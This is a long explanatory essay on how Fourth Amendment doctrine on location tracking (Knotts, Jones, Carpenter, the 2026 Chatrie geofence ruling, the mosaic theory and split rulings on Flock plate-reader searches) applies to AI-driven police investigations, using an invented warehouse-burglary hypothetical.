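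Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, agreed that there had been a search but thought it odd to decide a case about satellite tracking with "18th-century tort law". He focused on the long-term monitoring, since attaching the device had not by itself given the government any information. In passages quoted by Courthouse News, he proposed asking whether the tracking was more intrusive than a reasonable person would have anticipated. Relatively short monitoring on public streets would pass that test, but longer GPS monitoring "in investigations of most offenses" would not. His reason, as quoted by SCOTUSblog, was that people had always expected that the police would not, and mostly "simply could not", secretly record their every movement. Four weeks of traditional surveillance would have taken a large team and several vehicles. Alito made this practical difficulty part of the constitutional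 test, although the Court in *Knotts* had treated that sort of difficulty as irrelevant.

Scalia's objections to this are hard to dismiss. No precedent had held that whether a search occurred depends on the crime being investigated. Alito considered four weeks too long for a drug conspiracy, but Scalia saw no explanation of why. He also asked about two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. However, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the trespass rule has a gap, because the government would increasingly be able to track people through their phones and factory-installed vehicle systems without touching their cars.

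Sotomayor supplied the fifth vote for Scalia's opinion and also wrote separately. She agreed with Alito about long-term monitoring and argued that even short-term GPS tracking needed particular attention, because a record of someone's movements can show visits to a psychiatrist, a union meeting or a mosque. The government can store and mine that record for years, and because tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes the usual checks of limited police budgets and public hostility. She would have asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". She did not think it decisive that police might lawfully have gathered the same information by ordinary surveillance. She also suggested reconsidering the third-party doctrine, which she called "ill suited to the digital age".

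Sotomayor and the four justices in Alito's concurrence made five who thought that long-term GPS monitoring invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, as SCOTUSblog counted at the time. Their view was not the Court's holding. Sotomayor had joined the trespass opinion, and wrote that the harder questions could wait because the physical intrusion was enough to decide the case. The concurrences still became the main support for the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations can together be a search even if none of them is a search alone.

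### What an agent reading stored data would trigger

| Case | Support | What the rule depends on | Does an agent reading stored data trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* | 9 for the result, 5 for the opinion | A place: public roads | No search, unless the reserved dragnet question applies |
| *Karo* | 7 on indoor monitoring | A place: inside a home | Possibly, if the records are precise enough |
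| *Kyllo* | 5 to 4 | A place and a device | Probably not, without a new measurement of the house |
| *Jones*, majority | 5 | A physical act | No |
| *Jones*, concurrences | 5 across two opinions | Duration and, for Sotomayor, what the record reveals | The best fit, but not a holding |

In the invented warehouse case, the agent pulled a month of plate-reader sightings for 60 vehicles and used phone records from a data broker to find out where people slept. Nobody touched a car, so the trespass rule does not apply.

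The government would rely on *Knotts* for the vehicles, since the cameras recorded them on public roads. The imaginary police car is a poor comparison, because nobody had a reason to follow those 60 drivers until the month was over. But in 1983 the Court treated it as irrelevant whether officers could really have done the watching, and on that reasoning it need not consider the point now. The drivers' better argument rests on the question the Court reserved. A network that logs every passing vehicle, suspected or not, is close to what Knotts warned about, although cameras at fixed points leave gaps that a GPS tracker does not.

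The phone records raise *Karo* more directly. If a phone stays at one address overnight, police can infer that it, and probably its owner, is inside a particular home, which is close to the fact the Court said the government could not freely determine. But an app company gathered this data, whereas in *Karo* the government had planted the device, and the government would invoke the third-party doctrine. The records may also be too imprecise. If they place a phone in an apartment building but not in a particular apartment, the government could compare them to the beeper reading from the storage facility.

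The drivers' strongest claim rests on how long they were tracked. A month is slightly longer than the 28 days in *Jones*, and warehouse burglary is presumably among the "most offenses" Alito had in mind. His approach would help them much less if the agent had pulled three days of movements for each of 6,000 vehicles, since he was willing to allow short-term monitoring. That approach depends on how long police watch one person and very little on how many people they watch.

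The agent also inferred from regular morning stops at the same address that one driver was a patient at an addiction clinic. Under *Kyllo*, that inference is not itself a search. Of these opinions, only Sotomayor's concurrence gives real weight to what the government could learn about him from so few stops, and no other justice joined it.

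## How did phone-location records change the rule?

Five justices in *Jones* thought long-term GPS tracking invaded privacy, but they said so only in concurrences. The Supreme Court made that view law six years later in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had attached nothing to anyone's property and had ordered phone companies to hand over records. In *Chatrie* (2026), the Court went further and protected two hours of location data. The police in that case had no suspect when they asked for the data and used a database to look for one, as an AI investigator can.

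### Seven days of cell-site records

Cell phones connect to radio antennas called cell sites, most of them on towers. Smartphones do this several times a minute whenever they are on, even if nobody is using them. Each connection creates a time-stamped record of which site the phone used. Carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. A record places the phone somewhere in the area that the antenna covers, so it is more precise where sites are closer together.

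Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a series of store robberies in Michigan and Ohio. Prosecutors got his phone-location records without a warrant, using two court orders under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when phone and internet companies may disclose customers' data. The law required only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. According to the UNC School of Government's case summary, *Carpenter v. United States*, the first order sought 152 days of records from one carrier, which produced 127 days. The second sought seven days from another carrier, which produced two. Prosecutors used the records to place Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies.

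The Court held, five to four, that the government had conducted a search. Chief Justice John Roberts limited the holding to seven days or more of records, and left open whether police could get records for a shorter period without Fourth Amendment scrutiny. He did not explain why the line should fall at seven days, which was the number of days in the second order. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, called the cutoff arbitrary.

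Roberts gave several reasons for treating these records differently from the bank records in *Miller* and the dialed numbers in *Smith*. One was their depth, since people leave their cars but "compulsively carry" their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Another was their breadth, since carriers log every customer, not only suspects. Carriers also kept the records for up to five years, so police could choose a person to investigate and then trace trips made long before. Finally, the method was cheap and easy, whereas following someone for weeks took so much labor that police rarely did it.

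The last reason was that phone users have no real choice about sharing their location. Roberts wrote that carrying a phone is "indispensable to participation in modern society" and that a phone creates location records just by operating, without any decision by its owner. The Court therefore concluded that Carpenter had not voluntarily given his movements to his carrier, and it did not apply the third-party doctrine.

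Almost any large stored database lets an AI investigator search broadly, look into the past and do both cheaply. Databases differ far more widely in how much they reveal about a person's life and how freely people gave up the information, so arguments about other kinds of records have come to focus mainly on those two differences.

Roberts called the decision "narrow". It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. It did not cover ordinary security cameras, business records that happen to reveal someone's location, or tower dumps, in which a carrier lists every phone that connected to one site during a set period. Roberts did not say how many of his reasons had to apply to a new technology for the decision to cover it. Some federal courts were reluctant to extend *Carpenter* to other digital data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

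### How the geofence warrant worked

A geofence warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a given time. It is one kind of "reverse warrant", in which police start with evidence, such as the time and place of a crime, and use a company's data to find a suspect. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021, geofence warrants made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Apple reported 36 in 2022.

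Police turned to Google because of an optional service called Location History. It combined signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons, cell sites and GPS to log a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the owner wasn't using the phone. More than 500 million people had turned the service on. They could view their travels as a timeline, but Google kept the data on its own servers.

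At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. Police learned nothing more for over three weeks, then obtained a geofence warrant for the area within 150 meters of the credit union. The warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement.

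| Step | What Google gave police | Period | Area | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | Inside the circle | 19 |
| 2 | Further locations, still without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | Anywhere | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3 |

The officers chose which users to pass from one step to the next. The warrant's only guidance was that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the phones' movements with what they knew about the crime. One of the three names was that of Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. Prosecutors later charged him. According to Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, the evidence that followed from the location data may have included a matching gun, nearly $100,000 in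 bands signed by the teller, and a confession.

The lower courts disagreed about whether this was a search. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, said it was not, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed only two hours of data. The full court then split seven to seven on the question and upheld his conviction in a one-sentence opinion.

### Why the Court found a search

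On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police had searched Chatrie when they obtained his location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but thought the data was protected because it was Chatrie's own property.

Kagan first argued that Location History was more invasive than the records in *Carpenter*. The cell-site data had placed Carpenter within a sector of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, while Google could place Chatrie within about 20 meters. Carpenter's carriers logged him an average of 101 times a day, while Google typically logged a user 720 times. Location History could also estimate a phone's height above the ground, which could distinguish a doctor's office on the first floor from an apartment on the tenth.

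These figures describe the system at its best. The Congressional Research Service notes that Google reports each position with an estimate of its accuracy. A phone that appears just inside a 150-meter circle may therefore have been outside it. Kagan acknowledged that accuracy varies, but this hardly affects her comparison because the gap between the two technologies is so large. An error could matter a good deal, however, to a bystander whom the data wrongly places at a crime scene.

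Kagan then extended *Carpenter* from people to places. Roberts had worried that police could pick any person and reconstruct that person's past. Kagan reasoned that they could do the same with any place, such as a bank, a protest or a private home, because Google had in effect been monitoring it all along. If the detective's agent in the invented burglary case had demanded Google's records of everyone near the five warehouses, *Chatrie* would make that a search, even though nobody suspected any particular driver.

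Kagan also treated Location History as more like a personal journal than cell-site data is. Few people know that their carrier keeps cell-site records or would ask to see them. Google's users could edit their timelines and consulted them to remember a restaurant or a vacation.

### Whether two hours is too little

The government mainly argued that police had not conducted a search because they had obtained so little data. It said that short-term movements reveal little about someone's life, since one stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. It also cited *Knotts*, which held that officers had not conducted a search when they used a beeper to follow a car for hours.

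Alito made the same point in dissent, and precedent supported him. The concurrences in *Jones* had distinguished brief from long monitoring, and *Carpenter* rested on the privacy of "the whole" of a person's movements. The Court had left open the question of shorter periods because duration seemed to matter. In his view, two hours of tracking fell far short of the "all-encompassing record" that had troubled the Court in 2018.

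Kagan answered that a short record can be very revealing, because police can choose which hours and places to look at. They can ask who came to an abortion clinic on a particular morning, or who attended a political rally. More broadly, she wrote that the amount of information does not decide whether police have conducted a search: "Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies." The Court had found a search in *Kyllo* although the thermal imager picked up only heat, and in *Katz* although the FBI's recordings lasted only 18 minutes.

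This reasoning has a gap. In *Kyllo*, the walls of the house marked what was private before the agents arrived, so it made sense to protect any detail from inside, but phone records have no such boundary. *Carpenter* found an expectation of privacy in them largely because of how much they contained, and the majority in *Chatrie* relied on that finding while saying that the amount did not matter.

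Kagan's best reply is that a time limit does little to reduce officials' power when they pick a few hours from an "all-encompassing database", since they can reach all of a person's movements and select the useful ones with hindsight. On this view, the court should ask how much police can reach rather than how much they take. This position is coherent, but it goes well beyond *Carpenter*.

The part of *Chatrie* that matters most for AI investigators is that one query for a single phone's location at a single moment appears to be a search, just as a request for a month of data is. Under the government's approach, software could have made many requests, each too small to count as a search. Kagan raised this problem without mentioning AI. If police had a six-hour allowance, she asked, could an officer request records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would state and federal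 investigators each get their own allowance? An AI agent could easily divide its requests this way, but after *Chatrie* doing so would gain the government nothing.

In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026), a Stanford law professor, supported the government's side, arguing that there had probably been no search, mainly because Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. But he urged the Court not to rely on the short period or on the fact that the early results had no names attached.

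### Whether the place was public

Alito also argued that police had drawn their circle around a credit union, where customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in being seen. Some people took their phones on to private places during the two hours, but he considered that incidental. If the data had revealed what Chatrie did inside a home, a judge could exclude that part and keep the rest, as the Court had done with the beeper readings in *Karo*.

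The majority replied that the circle also covered the church, and that the second step had no geographic limit. The records from that step showed people going to homes, a school and a hospital. Alito answered that Chatrie could not assert the privacy rights of people who worshipped at the church. He had less of an answer on the second step, since the warrant itself let police follow nine people wherever they went.

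The government weakened its position at oral argument by accepting that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, though it said Chatrie had not gone home during the period. Kagan objected that officers cannot know beforehand what they will find, and that what a search turns up does not make it lawful or unlawful. In *Karo*, the Court had judged each beeper reading separately, over Justice Stevens's objection. In *Chatrie*, it treated access to the location record as a single act. That approach is simpler for a judge to apply and much harder for police to avoid by claiming that they obtained the sensitive parts by accident.

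### Whether Chatrie chose to share his location

The best argument against Chatrie was that he had opted in. Nobody can use a cell phone without creating cell-site records, but a phone works without Location History, and about two-thirds of Google's account holders did not use it. Alito compared Chatrie to the bank customer in *Miller*. Chatrie had received a service, and in return Google could use his data to sell advertising. Google had told users that it might share the data with law enforcement. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito on this point and on duration and place. She wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed information about his public movements.

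Kagan questioned how freely users had chosen. Google asked users to turn the service on when they set up an account, an Android phone or a Google app, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in that prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that police might get the records. She also doubted the two-thirds figure, since it appeared to include millions of people in countries where Google could not legally collect the data.

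Kagan then rejected the idea that courts should count users. The government had said that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of account holders had turned the service on. She asked what would happen if a popular feature later lost users, or if only one age group used it. Under such a test, neither the police nor the public could know in advance what was protected.

Her last argument has the broadest implications. Sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry all require the user to do more than switch on a phone, and all leave private material on a company's servers. If an opt-in were enough to end Fourth Amendment protection, very little on a smartphone would be protected. The majority held that people do not surrender their privacy to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

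This is hard to reconcile with *Miller* in principle, because writing a check was ordinary for a bank customer in 1973. Like *Carpenter*, the majority distinguished bank records by saying that location data reveals far more. Alito replied that card payments now show which clinics people visit and which causes they donate to. The majority did not explain why those records are less revealing than two hours of someone's movements.

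### Whether the case was worth deciding

In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Alito argued that the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure and should have waited. He also called the ruling an advisory opinion. Most of the Fourth Circuit's judges had separately concluded that the good-faith exception applied, which was enough to uphold Chatrie's conviction, and the Court did not disturb that conclusion. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent.

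Kagan answered that the Fourth Circuit was free to reconsider good faith, and that *Leon*, the case that created the good-faith exception, allowed courts to settle the constitutional question first to guide police. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although one appeals judge described Google as the only company known to respond to them.

Alito was right about the procedure, but he also complains in his dissent that the opinion has consequences far beyond it. The timing is a concern for anyone relying on such rulings to limit AI investigators, because police software can change many times before a court rules. The Court decided the first legal question in this case seven years after the robbery and about a year after Google had withdrawn the data.

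Another of Alito's arguments applies well to AI. Google searched its Location History files itself and gave police only a spreadsheet of who had been where. Alito compared this to a criminal who writes a private memoir about his crimes and has it proofread. If police asked the proofreader whether the man had been at the credit union, Alito thought, the writer would have no Fourth Amendment claim. The majority did not answer the comparison directly, but its holding implies that police cannot avoid a search by having a company look through the records and report only the result.

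### What the Fourth Circuit still has to decide

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding whether the search was lawful. The Fourth Circuit must decide whether the warrant had probable cause and enough particularity at each of its three steps. Chatrie argues that the first step was a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search authority the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid, and that the later steps gave the officers too much discretion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurrence that she would have held the second and third steps invalid. The Court noted that police may be able to run a geofence search without a warrant in an emergency.

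Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had accepted the general-warrant argument in *United States v. Smith* (2024). It reasoned that Google had to go through all 592 million accounts with Location History turned on to find the few that police wanted. Kerr took the opposite view, that a warrant with tight limits on time and space is valid at the first step, though he found the second step unclear.

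After the ruling, a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find Chatrie's warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). By October 20, 2026, the court had set the case for argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026), so the warrant's validity was still undecided.

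### Emails, search terms, chatbot logs and payments

The holding in *Chatrie* is limited to phone-location information. Alito predicted that this limit would not last, and wrote that it might as well be on "the dissolving paper sold in magic shops". In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the opinion surprising and expansive, and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

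How far the ruling extends to other records depends on how much they reveal and whether the user really shared them with the company, the two questions the majority asked about Location History. Emails, photos and stored documents have the strongest claim to protection. Kagan named them as things that users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers, and her argument about opt-ins assumes they are protected. These remarks are part of the Court's reasoning, not its holding, but a lower court would have trouble ignoring them. Police would also gain little by contesting the point, because the Stored Communications Act already requires a warrant for some stored communications.

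Tower dumps are close to the facts of *Chatrie*, although the Court did not specifically address them. Lower courts had split on them. A federal court in Michigan found that a five-hour dump was not a search because it was so much shorter than the seven days in *Carpenter*. That reasoning is very unlikely to hold now that duration does not matter.

Legal protection for search terms is less certain. With a "keyword warrant", police ask Google for everyone who searched for a particular term, such as the address of a house that later burned down. Google checks the term against billions of search records and returns the queries that contain it, at first without account names. The Congressional Research Service compares two state cases. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), a fatal arson case, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a keyword warrant involves a search under the state constitution. In *Commonwealth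 v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania rape and kidnapping case, the lead opinion found no expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches, reasoning that people can avoid leaving such a trail, for example by doing their research in a library.

The library argument looks weak after *Chatrie*. The government had likewise said that people could live without Location History, and the Court replied that the point of carrying a smartphone is to use what is on it. Search histories also reveal worries that location records would not show. But Kagan wrote about cell-phone users throughout, which leaves open whether the same search typed into a laptop has less protection. Alito thought search histories fell squarely within the third-party doctrine.

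A single odd question in a chatbot log can also be enough to find someone. In September 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect in a child exploitation case only by his username. He had told an undercover agent that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, so they got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories.

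The government could argue that someone who types a question to a chatbot is communicating with the company, as the bank customer in *Miller* did, rather than storing a private document. *Smith* gives that argument some support, because the Court refused to treat automatic equipment differently from a human operator. But the test in *Chatrie* is whether the user shared the information in the normal sense of wanting the company to see or use it. Most people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage probably want an answer and do not expect anyone at the company to read the question. By that test, chatbot logs are more like emails than checks, and they can reveal more than either.

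Payment records remain unprotected as long as *Miller* is good law. Alito pointed out that it is unclear whether location data from a service like Apple Pay would be protected, and that a company such as Google may hold records of one customer's payments, purchases and movements together. A card statement shows which shop a customer visited and on what date. An agent barred from a suspect's location records could therefore reconstruct some of the suspect's movements from bank records, which police can get with a subpoena.

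## Does combining many lawful observations become a search?

After *Chatrie*, police generally need a warrant for phone-location records, but they can learn some of the same things from records that don't require one, such as card payments. The Supreme Court has not said whether gathering enough of those records can be a search when obtaining each one is not. The main argument that it can is the mosaic theory, which began in the GPS case that later became *Jones*.

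### Four weeks on public roads

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction of Antoine Jones, Maynard's co-defendant. The government had relied on *Knotts* because the readings used at trial came only from public roads.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel, reasoned in two steps, which *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2010) describes. He first concluded that Jones had not actually exposed a month of movements to the public. Anyone might see one trip, but the likelihood that a stranger would observe all of them was "effectively nil". He then concluded that Jones had not exposed the month indirectly by exposing each trip, because the whole reveals more than the parts, "sometimes a great deal more". In one of his examples, a woman's visit to a gynecologist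 reveals little about her until she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. He read *Knotts* as a case about a single journey.

The same day, Orin Kerr explained the new idea in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces “Mosaic Theory” Of Fourth Amendment*, writing that police steps that are not searches can become one "when collected together". The Cato Institute pointed out that the government had already used a "mosaic" argument to refuse freedom-of-information requests, on the ground that harmless pieces of information could reveal a secret when combined. That doesn't settle what the Constitution protects, but it made it awkward for the government to deny that combining information adds anything.

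The full court declined to rehear the case. Dissenting from that D.C. Circuit (2010) order, Chief Judge David Sentelle argued that the panel had contradicted *Knotts*. He objected that the panel seemed to accept that Jones had no privacy interest in any single data point, yet thought he had "somehow acquired one" in the total. Sentelle reasoned that if each point is worth zero, the sum must also be zero. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *Chatrie* sixteen years later, was one of three judges who joined the dissent.

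The arithmetic is neat, but the gynecologist example does not fit it, because what the two trips reveal lies in the relation between them.

### How long, and counting what?

Kerr's objections were mostly practical. "One-month of surveillance is too long, the court says", he wrote in a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rules Against Long Term Warrantless GPS Tracking Of Suspect* (2010). He then asked about two weeks, a day and an hour, and whether officers were supposed to carry a "D.H. Ginsburg Aggregatormeter" to tell them when to get a warrant. According to *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), a magistrate judge in Brooklyn faced the same question within a year about a suspect's old cell-site records.

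Kerr developed the argument in a 2012 law review article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. He asked how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search, and which tools a court should count together. If police follow a suspect by GPS for a few days, then use a camera, then get phone records, a court could treat this as one mosaic or as three separate acts. He also asked how to measure the intrusion, since a month of precise tracking may reveal nothing about someone who stays home, while a single day may reveal an affair. Kerr preferred that courts keep judging each police step separately.

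He also thought the theory made police conduct unlawful retroactively, since the first day of tracking is lawful when it happens but becomes part of an illegal mosaic if officers keep going. This objection seems weaker than the others. Courts already accept that a lawful traffic stop can become unlawful when an officer prolongs it, without treating the first minute as illegal. A judge could likewise admit the first day's readings and exclude the rest.

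Defenders of the theory have replied to the line-drawing objection in two ways. Some accept a somewhat arbitrary time limit. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, proposed a statute in 2012 that would require probable cause once police had tracked someone in public for more than 48 hours in total. The Supreme Court's seven-day line in *Carpenter* is similar. Others, such as David Gray and Danielle Citron in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), proposed that courts ask whether a technology makes broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible if police may use it as they like, instead of counting days. Under this approach, which resembles the Court's later reasoning in *Chatrie*, an officer would know before starting whether a tool needs a warrant.

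Neither reply fully answers Kerr's question about which tools to count together, and that is the question an AI investigator makes urgent.

### What a few location points reveal

Computer scientists have tested Ginsburg's factual claim, and he was mostly right. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records covering 1.5 million people in a small European country. Each entry showed the hour of a call or text and the antenna that handled it. The researchers took a few random points from one person's records and checked how many other people's records contained the same points. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

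Blurring the data reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so by that rule the data would need to be about a thousand times coarser to halve it. A unique but unnamed record doesn't identify anyone until someone connects it to a person, for instance by knowing where that person was on four occasions. An agent with access to other databases can look for that connection.

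In *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), Steven Bellovin and colleagues tried to use machine learning to determine how long location tracking can last before it becomes a search. They described a competition in which researchers estimated phone users' gender, age, marital status and occupation from their location histories. They also cited a 2012 study of how predictions improve as phone data accumulates. Software became much better at identifying someone's partner after about five days of data. Its guesses about ethnicity barely improved until about five weeks, when they improved sharply, and they did so again after 28 weeks.

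Bellovin and colleagues took the jumps as support for a legal threshold. The jumps show that duration matters, but they occur at different times for different facts, which suggests that any single cutoff will be too long for some facts and too short for others. Better software would also change when the jumps occur.

### Planes over Baltimore and cameras on poles

The strongest appellate support for the theory came from *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A contractor flew planes that photographed about 90% of Baltimore for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared as blurred dots. The contractor kept the images for 45 days, and analysts could follow a dot backward or forward from a crime scene.

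A closely divided Fourth Circuit held that examining those images without a warrant was a search. The majority relied on *Carpenter* and compared the program to attaching an ankle monitor to everyone in the city, at least outdoors and in daylight. The planes did not fly at night, and people appeared in the images only as anonymous dots, but the court reasoned that police could identify them using other investigative techniques. It therefore judged the images partly by what police could learn from combining them with other information, which is the part of the reasoning that matters for an AI investigator.

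The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result the same year in a case about fixed cameras. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), agents investigating a methamphetamine ring mounted three cameras on utility poles and watched Travis Tuggle's home for about 18 months. The judges were uneasy about where such surveillance might lead, but they declined to adopt the mosaic theory and found no search. They reasoned that the cameras showed what any passerby could see at his home and did not record his movements elsewhere.

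A record of who visits a man's house, and when, over a year and a half may well reveal more about him than six weeks of movements shown as dots. If the test is what the combined observations reveal, the two decisions are hard to reconcile. They fit together better if courts protect only a record of someone's travels from place to place, which is how most judges have since read *Carpenter*.

### Plate readers before *Chatrie*

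Plate-reader networks fall between aerial surveillance and pole cameras. Each camera is fixed, like those in *Tuggle*, but a database connects sightings from different places. Flock alone operates about 120,000 cameras nationwide, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny*.

Courts had almost uniformly held that police do not conduct a search by querying license plate reader databases. In October 2025, a Virginia appeals court reversed a trial judge who had required a warrant, a ruling Flock Safety welcomed in *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras*. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Porter* (2026), an officer in Gautier, Mississippi, received an alert that a camera had spotted a car linked to a wanted man. The town had no more than ten cameras. The officer had failed to find the car after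 earlier alerts, and the court took this as evidence that the system was limited. Porter has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a 2026 case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Two residents sued over the city's 176 Flock license-plate cameras, which stand in 75 clusters. Over four and a half months, the cameras photographed one resident's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. In a typical 21-day retention period, the system recorded two or three full plate matches a day for each car. When the cameras photographed a car more than once in a day, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Both drivers were among the 5% the system captured most often.

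The judge compared this with the average of 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*. He likened Norfolk's system to the Baltimore images covered by a sheet of black paper with 75 holes in it. The system did not show where trips began or ended, so it did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. He accepted that a denser network could cross the constitutional line, but for Norfolk his answer was "not today". He also found that the residents had not shown that police could reveal the whole of someone's movements by combining the sightings with other techniques.

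Norfolk police had never run a query on either of them, so the residents' lawsuit was a weaker test than a criminal case in which police had used the data. The residents have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case.

### The split in autumn 2026

In May 2026, Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz noticed a Mazda with California plates on an Oklahoma highway. He ran the plate through Flock, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he then knew only that the car was from California. The results included 50 sightings in several states over about a month, according to *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026). Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels and held her for a police dog. Officers found methamphetamine.

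On October 1, federal judge Sara Hill ruled that the Flock query was an unconstitutional search and excluded the evidence that followed. She acknowledged that the cameras record less than a phone does. But phones also move through public places, she wrote, and the system collects information about every passing vehicle and gives it to police on demand. Reason quotes her comparison with ordinary life, where a friend might mention seeing your car last week but nobody says, "I have been following your car for the last 30 days". Hill wrote that Flock searches were "approaching" the dragnet practices the Supreme Court had left for later in *Knotts*.

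The ruling does not bind other courts, and three other federal courts in Oklahoma had ruled the other way, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). Flock expects a reversal. Hill also found that Alaniz had held Kyle too long after the stop. If an appeals court agrees that he was held too long, regardless of what the Flock records showed, it may not need to decide whether the query was a search. By October 7, the authorities had not said whether they would appeal.

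On October 2, the day after Hill's ruling, a California trial judge dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, a challenge to warrantless searches of data from nearly 500 city cameras. The suit relied on the state constitution, so its dismissal does not directly conflict with Hill's ruling, but Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) calls it a much more typical outcome for such cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Nishar and Crocker (2026), *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, that they will appeal.

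In November, Alabama federal judge Bill Lewis directly rejected Hill's reasoning in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, who had asked him to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis wrote that the system gives a "snapshot" of a car at one moment and retains only "a small amount of information" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He also declined to speculate about Flock's future capabilities. That is a fair criticism of Hill's remark that the network could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city, but it does not apply to the month of sightings that Alaniz actually had.

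The number of sightings does not explain why the cases came out differently. The approximate monthly rates below come from the figures in each case. *Bowers* is an earlier case that an Ohio federal judge listed in the *Sturdivant* ruling.

| Case | Sightings of a car | Monthly rate | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowers* (2021) | 106 over four and a half months | 24 | No |
| *Schmidt* (2026) | 2 to 3 a day | 60 to 90 | No |
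| *Kyle* (2026) | More than 50 in a month | 50 | Yes |

Kyle's car appeared about as often as the Norfolk cars, or somewhat less. Her case differed in that a deputy had looked her up, the sightings stretched across several states, and *Chatrie* had been decided between the two cases.

### From counting observations to classifying databases

Because *Chatrie* protects even two hours of phone-location data, Kerr's question about how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search no longer arises for records of that kind. Quantity still matters earlier, when a court decides whether a database is revealing enough to be protected at all. In *Maynard*, the mosaic was the set of observations police gathered about one man, but after *Chatrie* it is closer to the database they choose from.

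On this reading, Lewis's point that police obtain little information about any one driver matters only if it is true of the whole database. Flock's lawyer makes the better version of the argument in Goldsticker (2026), *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology*. He says that *Chatrie* concerned continuous, comprehensive tracking, whereas plate readers make separate observations on public roads. He has an obvious interest, but the difference he describes is real. Google typically logged a user 720 times a day, while Norfolk's cameras logged the two residents two or three times.

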